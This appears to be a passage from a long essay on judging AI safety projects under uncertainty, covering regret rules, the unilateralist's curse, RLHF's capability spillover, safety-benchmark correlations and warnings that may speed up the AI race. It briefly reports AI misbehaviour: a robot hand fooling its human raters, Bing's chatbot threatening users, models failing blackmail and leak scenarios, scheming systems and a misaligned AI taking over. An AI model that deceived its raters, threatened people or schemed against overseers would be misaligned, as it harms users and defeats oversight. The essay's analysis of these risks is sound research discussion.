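Another cautious rule is to choose the option whose largest possible *regret* is smallest, where regret is how far an option falls short of the best one in the same scenario. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* illustrates it with a dying lake. Adding iron acetate might save the lake, might be unnecessary because the lake will recover anyway, or might fail. The death of the lake counts as −12 and the chemical's side effects as −5. Under maximin, the town should do nothing, because the worst outcome is then −12, compared with −17 if it treats the lake and the treatment fails. Under the regret rule, it should treat the lake. The largest possible regret is 5 for treating the lake and 7 for doing nothing, since the town could end up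 with −12 when treatment would have given −5.

This rule selects C when applied to the average effects of A, B and C in each scenario. If alignment is hard, C is 32 units worse than B, but if alignment is easy, B is 47 units worse than C. So a rule that sounds cautious can select the riskiest option when that option's possible gain is large.

### Doing well across many futures

Robert Lempert and colleagues at the RAND Corporation developed robust decision making, a method for finding strategies that perform well compared with the alternatives across many plausible futures. The method is meant to improve decisions without requiring better predictions first. In *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty*, Lempert (2025) argues that relying on predictions can be counterproductive and sometimes dangerous for problems like climate change.

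The result depends on what "perform well" means. If it means doing better than no action, B performs well whatever the probability that alignment is hard, while C does so only when that probability is below about 63 percent. If it means coming within 10 units of the best option's expected value, C performs well from 0 to 72 percent and B from 47 to 100 percent. C's range is then wider, so a funder comparing only the widths would call C more robust.

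But comparing their widths makes sense only if each part of the range counts equally, which is very close to assigning probabilities. Mogensen and Thorstad (2022), in *Tough enough?*, discuss a version of this worry when they ask whether the method is plausible only because people tacitly rely on the kind of probabilities it was meant to avoid. The method is still useful for finding weaknesses, but a proposer who calls a project robust should state the standard of performance and the range of futures.

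### Caution about one's own contribution

*On the desire to make a difference* (Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues, 2022) argues that people who want to do good are often cautious about the wrong quantity. They want to be fairly sure that their own contribution helps, whereas a benevolent person would care how the world turns out.

One of their examples uses a fair coin. If nobody acts, the world is worth 10 units on heads and 0 on tails. A steady project adds 10 units either way. An uneven project adds nothing on heads and, say, 21 on tails.

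| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| World with no action | 10 | 0 |
| World with the steady project | 20 | 10 |
| World with the uneven project | 10 | 21 |

Both projects leave a 50 percent chance of a world worth 10. Otherwise, the steady project leads to a world worth 20 and the uneven one to a world worth 21, so the uneven project is better for the world. A donor who dislikes uncertainty about her own impact may still choose the steady project because it is certain to add something. Requiring a gain in every scenario can also favor the worse project, since it rules out the uneven one for adding nothing if the coin lands heads.

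Such caution can also lead a group to an outcome that every member thinks is worse. Suppose two donors each choose between a safe project, which saves two lives but does harm equivalent to losing 0.1 of a life, and a risky one, which saves either four lives or none. Exactly one of the two risky projects would succeed. If both donors choose the safe project, they save the equivalent of 3.8 lives, whereas they would be certain to save four if both took the risk.

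The projects in this example offset each other perfectly, which is rare. But when a funder's project is one of many that succeed or fail independently, their combined result is also fairly predictable, so there is a good case for letting each project take risks and judging it by expected value. This case is much weaker for projects that could all fail for the same reason.

A donor might reply that she wants her life to be meaningful, and that her sacrifice would be pointless if a long shot achieved nothing. Greaves and colleagues accept that many people feel this way, but answer that if she seeks meaning in benevolence, it is odd to find it in choices that are worse for the people she hopes to help. They leave room for moral reasons other than benevolence, and a duty not to cause harm may be one. Such a duty would justify a cap on harm more convincingly than a wish for a good personal record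 does.

### Acts that can't be undone

Caution makes more sense when an act is irreversible, because waiting may bring information that would change the decision. Economists call this benefit of waiting *quasi-option value*, which the OECD defines as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment.

At even odds, committing to C today is worth 11 units. If the funder could wait until she knew how hard alignment was, she would go ahead only if alignment was easy, and the plan would be worth 0.5 × 52, or 26 units. Waiting is better unless the delay reduces C's value by more than about 58 percent.

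*Quasi-Option Value* (Hanemann, 1985) points out that Arrow and Fisher, the economists who introduced the idea, assumed the information would arrive whether or not anyone acted. That may be false for AI safety. If people can learn how hard alignment is only by working on it, a funder won't find out by waiting. Inaction can also be irreversible, if it allows a catastrophe that the project would have prevented.

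### The unilateralist's curse

In 1859 a grazier named Thomas Austin imported a dozen or two European rabbits to Australia. He reportedly said that "the introduction of a few rabbits could do little harm". The rabbits multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland.

Many other people could have introduced rabbits, and only one person had to think it was a good idea. *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) shows why such decisions tend to go wrong even when everyone means well. In its model, several people each estimate the value of a project that any of them could launch alone. Their errors are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and each person goes ahead if her estimate is above zero.

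Suppose the project's true value is −1. A person will wrongly go ahead only if she overestimates it by more than 1, which happens about 16 percent of the time. With N people, the chance that at least one goes ahead is about 1 − 0.84^N, or 50 percent for four people, 58 percent for five and 82 percent for ten.

One remedy is for everyone to demand a higher estimate before acting. If projects' true values are normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of 1, the best threshold for that estimate is 0.54 for two people and 1 for four. With a threshold of 1, the chance that any of the four launches the project worth −1 falls from 50 percent to about 9 percent. The higher threshold does little harm, since a project worth +1 still goes ahead about 94 percent of the time.

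A majority vote works even better in the model. Among five people, a project worth −1 wins a majority only about 3 percent of the time. Giving everyone a veto would be a mistake, because it would block too many good projects. If any of the five can block a project worth +1, there is a 58 percent chance that somebody will.

People also have to decide who votes. A vote among those able to launch a project leaves out anyone who thought it was a bad idea and therefore never developed the ability. In AI, a vote among the companies that can train frontier models would leave out people who stayed away because they thought the work was too dangerous. Bostrom and colleagues also describe a case in which two of three capable actors favour a project while almost all of the millions it would affect oppose it. They suggest that a vote among everyone affected might be morally better.

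Critics reply that history has often vindicated people who acted alone. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which showed how badly the Vietnam War was going, although most colleagues with access to them would presumably have voted against leaking them. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* emphasises that Bostrom and colleagues themselves doubt whether the historical record supports more conformity. Bostrom and colleagues answer that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that past scholars may have been so deferential that a bias towards acting alone did some good.

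*Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* objects to treating the curse as a flaw that affects every kind of agent. The calculation for four people supports this objection, because those who raise their thresholds avoid most of the harm.

A funder needs to know whether others had the chance to back the project and declined. If nine informed funders turned it down, she should suspect that her estimate is too high, but their inaction isn't evidence if they never saw the proposal. If all ten rely on the same report, their errors aren't independent, so their agreement is weaker evidence.

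People who bear a risk they didn't choose are also entitled to a stronger justification than one funder's estimate of expected value, because they may disagree with her probabilities. A project that helps on average in every scenario they take seriously is much easier to justify to them. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes proposals that would require anyone proposing a risky activity to show, to an agreed standard, that it is safe. Under a milder version, opponents would first have to offer some evidence of serious or irreversible harm.

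### Redesigning the project

A funder who dislikes all the available choices can try to change one of them. Suppose she splits C into a pilot at one-twentieth of the full size and a main stage. Suppose also that effects are proportional to size and that the pilot shows whether the whole project would go well or badly. She then follows a stopping rule under which the main stage goes ahead only if the pilot goes well.

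If alignment is hard, a bad result is now a loss of 2 units instead of 40, and the average is 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 2, or +0.4. If alignment is easy, the average is 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 1, or +59.6.

| Version of C | Average if easy | Average if hard | Expected value | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All at once | +52 | −30 | +11 | 20 |
| Pilot that reveals every failure | +59.6 | +0.4 | +30 | 1 |
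| Pilot that misses one failure in ten | +58.8 | −2.6 | +28.1 | 2.9 |

With a perfect pilot, C has the highest expected value, helps on average in both scenarios and just meets the cap on expected loss. If the pilot misses one failure in ten, C is still an excellent bet but fails the other two tests. People also have to follow the stopping rule, so it helps to write down in advance which results would end the project and to give the decision to someone whose job doesn't depend on the project.

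Some harms don't shrink with the size of the pilot, because even a small project can produce a paper that gives away a technique. Delaying publication is more useful here than keeping the pilot small, because researchers can't take back a disclosure. In 1939 the physicist Joseph Rotblat realised that a chain reaction in uranium could produce an enormous explosion, and at first he decided to tell nobody. When war broke out, he feared a German bomb and confided in colleagues, which set off Britain's atomic bomb project. He later concluded that he had overestimated the German threat.

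Delaying a paper's publication can turn a net loss into a net gain. Suppose publishing it now would do 6 units of good by helping safety researchers and 8 units of harm by speeding up rival companies, a net loss of 2. Sharing it privately for a year first might reduce the good to 5 and the harm to 3, a net gain of 2. This won't work if the paper leaks or another team is about to publish the same result.

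When several teams could publish, they need a common rule. Some people thought two studies in the early 2000s could help makers of biological weapons, and a group of scientific journals then agreed to screen papers for such dangers and seek outside advice. In 1974 American microbiologists agreed to stop research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources, until they could discuss its safety. The pause held until a conference at Asilomar in February 1975, where they agreed on guidelines for resuming the work. The pause was easier for everyone to accept because they had decided in advance what would end it.

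### Wording the claim

Anyone defending a project can use the following form of words and leave out the parts that their claim doesn't need:

> Compared with [baseline], [intervention] changes [what is being counted] by an average of [amount] in each of these scenarios: [list]. The scenarios have probabilities of [figures], which gives an expected value of [amount]. The chance of leaving things worse is [figure], the expected loss is [amount], and the average loss in the worst 5 percent of outcomes is [amount]. The conclusion would change if [condition].

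A claim of low backfire risk needs the baseline, the figures for harm and the probabilities behind them. A claim of positive sign needs the list and the averages, but no probabilities for the scenarios. A claim of high expected value needs those probabilities, and it should also name the alternative that the project has to beat. All three need the last sentence. For B, the full statement would read:

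Compared with no action, B improves the outcome by an average of 5 units if alignment is easy and 2 units if it is hard. If the two scenarios are equally likely, its expected value is 3.5 units. It has a 35 percent chance of leaving things worse, an expected loss of 12.5 units and an average loss of 40 units in the worst 5 percent of outcomes. B's estimated chance of success when alignment is hard is 60 percent. If that chance were 57 percent or lower, B would help on average only if alignment is easy.

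## Alignment research that also makes AI more capable

Alignment researchers try to make AI systems do what people want, which is also what customers pay for. Good alignment research therefore often makes AI more useful, and people in the field have long argued about how much it also speeds up the development of dangerous systems. Much of the argument concerns reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a method that trains a model using people's ratings of its answers.

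### How safety work spills over

The most direct capabilities spillover from alignment research is a better product. A company can't easily sell a model that confidently makes up facts, or one that any customer can prompt to abuse other people. Research on honesty and robustness helps with both problems, whatever the researchers' motive, and the extra revenue helps pay for the next model.

A technique may also turn out to be more general than it looked. Telling a model to think step by step seemed like a modest way to get better answers, but it helped lead to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

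Safety projects also train people and build tools. The OpenAI team that applied human feedback to language models had to build software for working with large models, and people who learn to do that can later do it for other purposes. Paul Christiano, who worked on RLHF at OpenAI and later led the team, considers this the better argument against such work. He thinks safety-minded people may have done more harm by helping to train language models at all than by developing RLHF.

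Safety work can also remove an obstacle to release. If leaders are holding back a model because of a known fault, fixing the fault brings the release forward.

Safety research can also slow capability progress. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) models a company that gives 50 percent of its computing power to capability research, 5 percent to safety research and the rest to customers. These shares are assumptions, but the paper's argument applies to any company short of chips. Computing power used for safety research can't advance the frontier, so a safety team slows the company's next model a little, even if the team's discoveries also speed that model up.

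### How RLHF works

People can often recognise a good answer even when they can't write down rules for producing one, and RLHF makes use of this. A typical version has five steps:

1. Engineers train a model to predict the next word in an enormous amount of text. If a user asks it a question, it may answer, or it may continue with more questions, because lists of questions are common in the text it learned from.
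2. People write examples of good answers, and the engineers train the model to imitate them.
3. The model writes several answers to the same request, and people choose the ones they prefer.
4. The engineers use these choices to train a second model, called a *reward model*, to give each answer a score. In the usual formula, the probability that people prefer answer 1 to answer 2 is 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂)), where r₁ and r₂ are the scores. If the scores are 2 and 1, people should prefer the first answer about 73 percent of the time.
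5. The first model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and the engineers adjust the first model to make high-scoring answers more likely. They subtract a penalty if it drifts too far from where it started, since otherwise it may find nonsense that the reward model happens to like.

The resulting model produces answers people rate highly, which are not always good answers. This kind of training produced the robot hand that fooled its human judges. Christiano knew that the method would fail where people can't judge the answers. He thought researchers needed to get the basic version working before they could make much progress on those harder cases.

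### The dispute over ChatGPT

OpenAI used RLHF to train ChatGPT, which it released in November 2022. In early 2023, Christiano defended his work in a forum post, and Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, challenged him in the comments.

Habryka thought ChatGPT had set off a race between Google and Microsoft. He estimated that it had led to about $10 billion of extra investment in AI, and he credited RLHF with at least half of that. After reading an estimate that ChatGPT had gained 100 million monthly users within two months of its release, he raised his estimate of its overall impact by half.

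Christiano at first found the $10 billion figure unreasonable, but he had been thinking of a smaller total for AI investment. Habryka put the 2023 total at $200 billion to $500 billion, including what companies such as Google spent on their own projects. An extra $10 billion would be a 2 to 5 percent increase on that total, which Christiano was willing to accept. He guessed that such an increase would bring advanced AI forward by one or two weeks, and that the release of ChatGPT as a whole had brought it forward by one to four weeks. Habryka guessed eight to sixteen weeks. He thought the extra money went disproportionately to companies trying to build very powerful AI, and he saw some chance that the release had made the race much worse.

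These estimates are for ChatGPT as a whole, so they overstate RLHF's effect unless ChatGPT would have failed completely without it. Christiano thought ChatGPT succeeded mainly because it was an easy-to-use chat assistant released before the public had noticed how good language models had become. He expected it would have done about as well if OpenAI had trained it only to imitate good conversations, as in the second step above. RLHF sped things up by one to three days if it accounted for a tenth of Christiano's one to four weeks, and by four to eight weeks if it accounted for half of Habryka's figure.

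Christiano and Habryka looked for natural experiments. OpenAI had trained text-davinci-002 to imitate answers that reviewers rated highly, and had trained its successor, text-davinci-003, with a reward model. Christiano had seen comparisons in which text-davinci-003 was only modestly better. Habryka pointed to Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which began insulting and threatening users in February 2023. One observer had guessed that Microsoft trained it without RLHF, and Habryka took its behaviour as evidence that the next best alternative to RLHF didn't produce something a company could sell. Christiano replied that Microsoft had probably just trained it badly, since it repeated itself in ways that other models without RLHF did not.

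Neither comparison isolates the effect of RLHF, because the models may have differed in other ways. Christiano also expected other people to develop the method once it mattered commercially, though this would reduce its benefit as well as its harm. I would put little weight on anyone's exact number of weeks, but the dispute is useful for identifying the facts that number depends on.

### Christiano's ratio

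Christiano also estimated the spillover from AI safety research as a whole, by multiplying three factors:

- *A* is the number of researchers working on existential safety, divided by the number of all AI researchers. He used 1 to 10 percent, depending on how broadly one defines safety work.
- *B* is how much a safety researcher who ignores spillover speeds up capabilities, compared with doing capabilities work directly. He used 10 percent.
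- *C* is the harm of speeding up capabilities by a month, divided by the benefit of speeding up safety research by a month. He used 10.

Suppose safety researchers produce a month of safety progress. If they had worked on capabilities instead, they would have added about *A* months of capabilities progress. Their safety work adds a fraction *B* of that as a side effect, or *A* × *B* months. Each of those months does *C* times as much harm as a month of safety progress does good. The harm is therefore *A* × *B* × *C* times the benefit, which is 1 percent at the low end (0.01 × 0.1 × 10) and 10 percent at the high end.

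Christiano's own guess was about 1 percent. He thought research accounts for less than 30 percent of what brings advanced AI closer, because better chips, practical experience with products and a growing workforce matter too.

He said that other people in AI safety seemed to use a much higher value for *B*, often about 1, or as much as 10 for "good alignment work". The next table repeats the calculation with their figures, keeping *C* at 10 and leaving out the 30 percent correction.

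| Value of *B* | Harm as a share of benefit if *A* is 1% | Harm as a share of benefit if *A* is 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (Christiano) | 1% | 10% |
| 1 | 10% | 100% |
| 10 | 100% | 1,000% |

At 100 percent, safety research does as much harm as good. With the correction, the three rows become 0.3 to 3 percent, 3 to 30 percent and 30 to 300 percent, so only a *B* well above 1 makes the research harmful on average. *B* is unlikely to be 10 for the whole field, since a typical safety researcher would then speed up capabilities ten times as much as someone hired to do so. But it could be that high for a few projects. RLHF may be one of them, because few companies were working on it and it turned out to be useful in almost every product.

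The compute paper assumes that safety research gets a tenth as much computing power as capability research. That ratio matches Christiano's upper figure for *A*, though his figure is about people. In 2023 he set *C* at 10 and expected it to rise as the rest of the world began preparing for advanced AI, because a month's delay is worth more when more people are using the time well. By his reasoning, *C* should be higher in late 2026. If it were 30, his upper estimate would be 30 percent instead of 10.

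*C* also depends on how alignment progress happens. Nate Soares, another alignment researcher, thinks much of it is serial, meaning each step has to wait for the one before, so adding people can't speed it up much. Capabilities work is easier to divide among many people. If he is right, losing a month is far worse than *C* = 10 implies. With *A* and *B* both at 10 percent, the harm equals the benefit when *C* reaches 100. Christiano disagrees and says he hasn't seen much evidence for Soares's view.

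### Whether small accelerations add up

*Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* (2023), a reply to Christiano from the AI safety company Conjecture, argued that progress looks exponential for long periods, so a small step taken early can have large effects later. It also said that if every alignment researcher dismissed their own contribution as small, the accelerations "would quickly add up".

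The first argument is weaker than it sounds. If capability doubles every *d* months, a sudden jump by a factor *f* brings every later milestone forward by *d* × log₂ *f* months. With a doubling time of twelve months, a 5 percent jump brings them forward by about 26 days, whether it happens one year or ten years before the first dangerous system, even though the gap in capability keeps growing. A commenter on *Don’t accelerate problems you’re trying to solve* pointed out that the post's graph showed a "slight increase" equal to a third to a half of the time remaining, which is a very large step.

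The commenter suggested asking how long everyone else would have taken to make the same progress. This test also works when growth is faster than exponential, provided the speed of progress depends only on how capable AI already is. If other inputs such as chip factories grow at their own pace, the time saved may shrink. Conjecture replied that an early discovery could attract $2 billion, which would then grow by 20 percent a year. That would be about $12 billion after ten years, but that figure doesn't measure how much sooner a dangerous system would arrive.

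Christiano thought the world later regains some of the time it loses when AI progress speeds up. An *overhang* is a gap between what AI can do and what people have noticed it can do. Investment jumps when people notice, so closing the gap early makes the later jump smaller. He suggested that making AI look a year more advanced might bring the dangerous period forward by only half a year. The world would then lose a year now and regain half a year later, which would break even if later time were twice as valuable. He didn't claim that this made faster progress good, and he thought faster progress had probably become harmful on balance around the time of GPT-3, in 2020.

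Conjecture objected that nobody can draw a clear line between closing an overhang and discovering new capabilities. In the same comments, a member of the research group AI Impacts described a small, preliminary study of past technologies, which found no sign that a large advance slowed later progress. Christiano's argument also gets weaker as dangerous systems get closer, because there is less time left to recover what was lost.

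Conjecture's second argument is right that small accelerations can add up to a large one. If the effects are additive, a thousand projects that each bring advanced AI forward by half a day together bring it forward by about sixteen months. But the projects' benefits add up too, and Christiano's ratio already covers the whole field. The argument shows that the total harm may be large, which matters for a claim of low backfire risk, but it doesn't show that the harm exceeds the benefit.

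### What safety benchmarks can reveal

Some people hoped to replace such guesses with measurements. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) examined whether AI safety tests measure anything besides general capability. The title refers to presenting capability improvements as progress on safety.

They collected the scores of 26 chat models and 27 base models, which lack the extra training that makes a chat assistant, on tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. They standardised the scores and found the first principal component, the weighted combination of scores along which the models differed most. It accounted for about 71 percent of the variation among chat models, and they used each model's position on it as its capabilities score. They then calculated the Spearman correlation between this score and the results of each safety benchmark, to measure how similarly the two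 ranked the models.

MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena are common measures of how well a model matches human preferences. In MT-Bench, a language model grades answers to conversational questions, and in Chatbot Arena, people vote for the better of two anonymous answers. For chat models, the correlation with general ability was 78.7 percent for MT-Bench and 62.1 percent for Chatbot Arena. The capability tests correlated with each other at 67.5 percent on average, so the two alignment benchmarks were about as closely related to general ability as another capability test would be.

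Other benchmarks gave very different results. For a test of sycophancy, the tendency to repeat a user's preferred answer, the correlation was −66.8 percent, so more capable models did worse. For MACHIAVELLI, which measures harmful and power-seeking behaviour in text adventure games, it was −49.9 percent.

The 78.7 percent correlation describes how existing models differ from one another, so it does not measure the spillover from alignment research, which is what a piece of research changes. Suppose three models have capabilities scores of 1, 2 and 3 and safety scores of 10, 20 and 30, which gives a correlation of 100 percent. A new technique that adds 5 to every safety score and leaves capability alone has no spillover, but the correlation stays at 100 percent. The correlation also stays the same if a technique adds a point to every capabilities score, however much that speeds up development.

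Ren and colleagues give an example that supports this distinction. The Brier score measures how accurate a model's stated confidence is. Its correlation with accuracy across chat models was 95.5 percent, but they accept that it may isolate calibration well when researchers compare techniques on a single model. They claim that developers can use a benchmark with a high correlation for safetywashing, and their evidence supports this.

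*A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) proposes a fund that would pay only for projects whose correlation with capabilities, measured in this way, is below a set limit. Such a fund could reject a useful technique because more capable models happen to score higher on its benchmark, and accept one that lets every company train models faster.

Newer measurements suggest that the correlations are also unstable. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, tested up to 22 models released in 2024 and 2025 on benchmarks for AI agents. In one benchmark, R-Judge, a model judges whether records of an agent's behaviour show something unsafe. Its correlation with MMLU, a standard knowledge test, was 71 percent when they averaged accuracy on safe and unsafe records, but only 16 percent when they counted just the safe ones. The correlation for safe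 records had been 85 percent across the first nine models, and fell as they added more. More knowledgeable models also tended to do worse at avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios, with a correlation of −44 percent.

*Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) reviews 40 benchmarks and notes several in which more capable models were easier to attack or misbehaved more. These results weaken the idea that safety improves automatically as models become more capable. They therefore strengthen the case for separate safety research, but they don't measure its side effects.

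Researchers could measure spillover more directly by training two copies of the same model, one with the technique and one without, and comparing their capabilities. They would still have to estimate which companies would adopt the technique and what those companies would have used instead.

### Speeding up the abilities that alignment needs

By 2026 some safety researchers were proposing to deliberately make AI better at certain things. Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* considers a company that hands its safety research and strategic decisions to AI systems. These systems would need good judgement on questions where nobody can check the answer, such as whether a plan for aligning a more powerful AI makes sense. The post recommends using systems only slightly more capable than the job requires, because weaker systems are easier to oversee and less likely to be scheming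 (secretly working towards their own goals).

If AI learns to write software long before it learns to judge such plans, the company may have to wait for a much more capable and dangerous system before it can hand over. Improving AI's judgement relative to its general ability would let the company hand over sooner. Redwood Research still considers a rushed handover hugely risky and would much prefer more time.

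Wei Dai's *Increasing AI Strategic Competence as a Safety Approach* suggested a different use for better judgement. AI systems that understood strategy well enough might realise that rapid self-improvement was too dangerous and help people arrange a pause. Dai warned that if the systems weren't aligned, better strategy could help them take over. One commenter agreed that AI needs strategic competence but worried about a moderately misaligned system that had it.

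Critics doubt that anyone can improve these abilities without improving others too. AI systems are poor at alignment research partly because they reason badly when nobody can check the answer, and the same weakness holds back their research on capabilities. Training on logic puzzles has improved models' results on unrelated mathematics tests, so training on philosophy might also improve other abilities. Faster AI progress would also leave less time for work that AI can't speed up much, such as campaigning for a pause. A company also can't safely hand work over to a system it doesn't trust, however good the system's judgement is.

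Supporters sometimes answer that a small project is unlikely to add much when companies already spend billions. But many also say that companies are neglecting these abilities and that progress on them would be fairly easy. If that's true, and the abilities are useful for capabilities research, a small project could speed up that research too.

*Anti-Slop Interventions?* argues that the overlap between alignment and capabilities research may be welcome. It builds on the argument that catastrophe is most likely to come from "slop", AI work that looks convincing but is wrong, rather than from scheming. A company that relied on such work could believe it had solved alignment when it hadn't. If this is the main danger, an AI that reasons more carefully is both safer and more capable. The research group Forethought thinks governments could encourage helpful abilities with grants and prizes while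 restricting only the most dangerous ones.

The critics seem to be right that supporters have to show the improvement stays narrow. One test would be to train a model to judge philosophical arguments and check whether it also gets better at planning AI experiments. If both scores rise equally, the project is mostly ordinary capabilities research. Without such results, people can easily believe what suits them. A comment on *A note about differential technological development* observes that the benefits of such work lie mostly in the future, so a researcher can reach either conclusion and will tend to choose the one that favours her own project.

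### Solving the problems that leaders can see

Dai also made a more general argument against much alignment research in *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* (November 2025). He argues that leaders tend to delay releasing a system because of problems they can see, so solving those problems brings the release forward and leaves less time to solve the hidden ones. He concludes that work on highly visible problems has low or even negative expected value, and that making a hidden problem visible is almost as good as solving it.

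On this view, a useful project can become harmful partway through. A team that makes a hidden problem obvious to leaders has done something very useful, but if it then solves that problem while other problems remain hidden, it may start to do harm.

The argument depends on how likely leaders are to delay a release until a visible problem is solved. Suppose, as an invented example, that failing to solve a hidden problem before release would do 100 units of harm, and that each extra year before release raises the chance of solving it by 10 percentage points. A team solves a visible problem a year sooner than anyone else would have. If leaders would have waited for the solution, the team's work brings the release forward by a year and adds 10 units of expected harm. If they would have released the system anyway, the work prevents 20 units of harm and doesn't change the release date. If the probability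 that leaders would have waited is *w*, the expected value of the work is 20 × (1 − *w*) − 10 × *w*, which is positive if *w* is below two-thirds.

Several commenters thought *w* was low. One recalled that about a week after xAI's chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler", the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with the company. That is only one episode, and leaders may take a system that deceives its developers more seriously than one that offends the public. But Dai's argument holds only if leaders will wait, which competition discourages.

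Other commenters were suspicious of any argument that people will respond badly to an improvement. Dai answered that the usual argument against capabilities research has the same form, since a more capable AI does harm only if people release it before it is safe. Someone who accepts one argument can't reject the other just because of its form.

Dai reads Christiano's defence of RLHF as an argument that some visible problems have to come first, because researchers may need to align today's models to gain the skills for aligning systems that people can't supervise. Dai asks in response whether there are even less visible problems that would be safer and more valuable to work on. The alignment researcher John Wentworth worries instead that progress on visible problems often makes the hidden ones worse, and his main example is RLHF.

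### The three tests

Suppose researchers plan to develop and publish a new training method that, like RLHF, makes models follow instructions more reliably. The baseline is a world where they don't develop it.

The claim of low backfire risk is hard to defend for this kind of method. Suppose that bringing advanced AI forward raises the chance of human extinction by 0.02 percentage points per week. In a world of eight billion people, one week, the low end of Christiano's estimate for ChatGPT, would add 1.6 million expected deaths. Sixteen weeks, the top of Habryka's, would add about 26 million. The method may prevent more deaths than it causes, and its net expected loss may be much lower. But its inventors can't call the downside small merely because a week is a short time or because the benefit is much larger. The claim is easier to defend for a project that yields no general method, such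 as a test of whether one company's monitoring works.

Alignment research that also makes AI more capable probably doesn't have a positive effect in every scenario. It may do harm on average if alignment needs many years of work that must be done in sequence, or if leading developers would otherwise have held back their systems until someone solved the problem. Another danger is the bad principal problem, in which an aligned AI serves someone who wants to do harm. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) treats it as an open empirical question whether alignment work will make catastrophic misuse more likely. Ball and Hackemann still consider alignment research essential, but say in *The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit* (2026) that people already use alignment methods for censorship and manipulation.

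The case for alignment research is strongest as a claim about expected value. On Christiano's figures, spillover cancels at most a tenth of the field's value. A critic who thinks the field does harm has to defend a much higher *B* or *C*, or argue that the research doesn't make AI safer. Christiano suspects that the real disagreement is often about whether it does. A single method can still be much worse than the average, and the estimates for RLHF are too far apart to support a confident verdict.

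People often move from "the spillover is small" to "the work helps in every scenario". Another set of invented figures shows why this doesn't follow:

| Scenario | Probability | Safety benefit | Harm from spillover | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment research can make up for lost time | 95% | 10 | 0.5 | +9.5 |
| Alignment needs many years of serial work | 5% | 5 | 12 | −7 |
| Average | | 9.75 | about 1.1 | about +8.7 |

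On average, the harm is only about 11 percent of the benefit, close to the top of Christiano's range, so the research is an excellent bet. But if alignment needs many years of serial work, the research does more harm than good on average. Someone who put the probability of that scenario above 58 percent would reject the research.

The opposite mistake is to conclude that work is net negative because it has some spillover. In the table, spillover does some harm in both scenarios, but the expected value is clearly positive. Conjecture calls it "obviously bad" to speed up public progress towards advanced AI. This can sound like an objection to any alignment research that also advances capabilities, but Conjecture explained in the comments that it was mainly worried about people who advance capabilities deliberately and justify this as a help to alignment. Acceleration is the purpose of their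 work, so Christiano's estimate of 10 percent for *B* doesn't apply to it.

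## Warnings about AI risk that speed up the race

Alignment researchers can speed up AI by inventing something useful. People who warn about AI may also do so, because anyone who hears that a technology could decide humanity's future may conclude that it would be worth controlling. Critics of the AI safety movement say that its warnings have caused *race acceleration*, which means that AI development becomes faster or less careful because companies or states compete harder.

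### How a warning could backfire

The suspected mechanism has four steps:

1. Someone argues that advanced AI will be powerful enough to cause a catastrophe.
2. A listener who had thought little about AI comes to believe that it will be very powerful.
3. The listener decides that someone will build it anyway, and that it would be safer in his own hands than in a rival's.
4. He founds or funds a company, or starts a government programme, and his rivals respond by working faster.

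Whether this happens depends on which half of the warning has more effect. Suppose a government is considering a crash programme that would raise its chance of getting advanced AI first from 40 to 60 percent. It values being first at 40 units, so it expects to gain 0.2 × 40, or 8 units. It also thinks haste would add one percentage point to the chance of a catastrophe in which it would lose 1,000 units. That is an expected loss of 10 units, so it doesn't race.

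A warning then persuades the government that AI is both more powerful and more dangerous than it had thought. It now values being first at 200 units, so it expects to gain 40 from the programme. It also expects to lose 10 units for each percentage point that haste adds to the chance of catastrophe, so it breaks even at four points. If it thinks haste adds three points, it expects to lose 30 and decides to race, but at five points it expects to lose 50 and still holds back.

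A warning could have this effect on several kinds of listener, and the evidence needed is different for each.

| Channel | Suspected effect | Evidence that the warning was the cause |
|---|---|---|
| Founders | People start AI companies because they have heard how powerful AI will be | Letters or emails from before the founding that give this reason, and signs that the founders would otherwise have done something else |
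| Talent and money | Researchers and investors move into AI | A jump in hiring or investment after a warning, with no new product to explain it |
| Rivalry between states | Governments try harder to get AI first | New spending or weaker rules that officials link to the warning |
| Political polarisation | One side rejects AI safety because the other side supports it | Surveys of the same people before and after, or experiments that show the warning to people chosen at random |

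### The founders of DeepMind and OpenAI

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in 2010 to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most of what people can. The philosopher Émile Torres argued in the 2024 Salon article *AI doomers have warned of the tech-pocalypse* that people who feared AI had helped the company get started. Eliezer Yudkowsky, perhaps the best-known person who expects AI to kill everyone, had co-founded the yearly Singularity Summit conference with the engineer Ray Kurzweil and the investor Peter Thiel. Hassabis and Legg spoke there in 2010. Afterwards Hassabis went to Thiel's house and asked for money, and Thiel offered $1.85 million. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who had learned to fear AI from Yudkowsky's blog posts, invested the following year.

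This second-hand account is fairly good evidence that people who worried about AI helped DeepMind, but weaker evidence that their warnings did. The founders seem to have already had their plan when they found an investor through the summit, which covered the promise of AI as well as its dangers. Legg contributed to a mailing list that Yudkowsky set up in 2001, whose topics included "strategies to accelerate the Singularity", so the promise may have attracted him more than the danger. He called AGI his "number 1 risk for this century" in 2011, but he had already co-founded the company by then.

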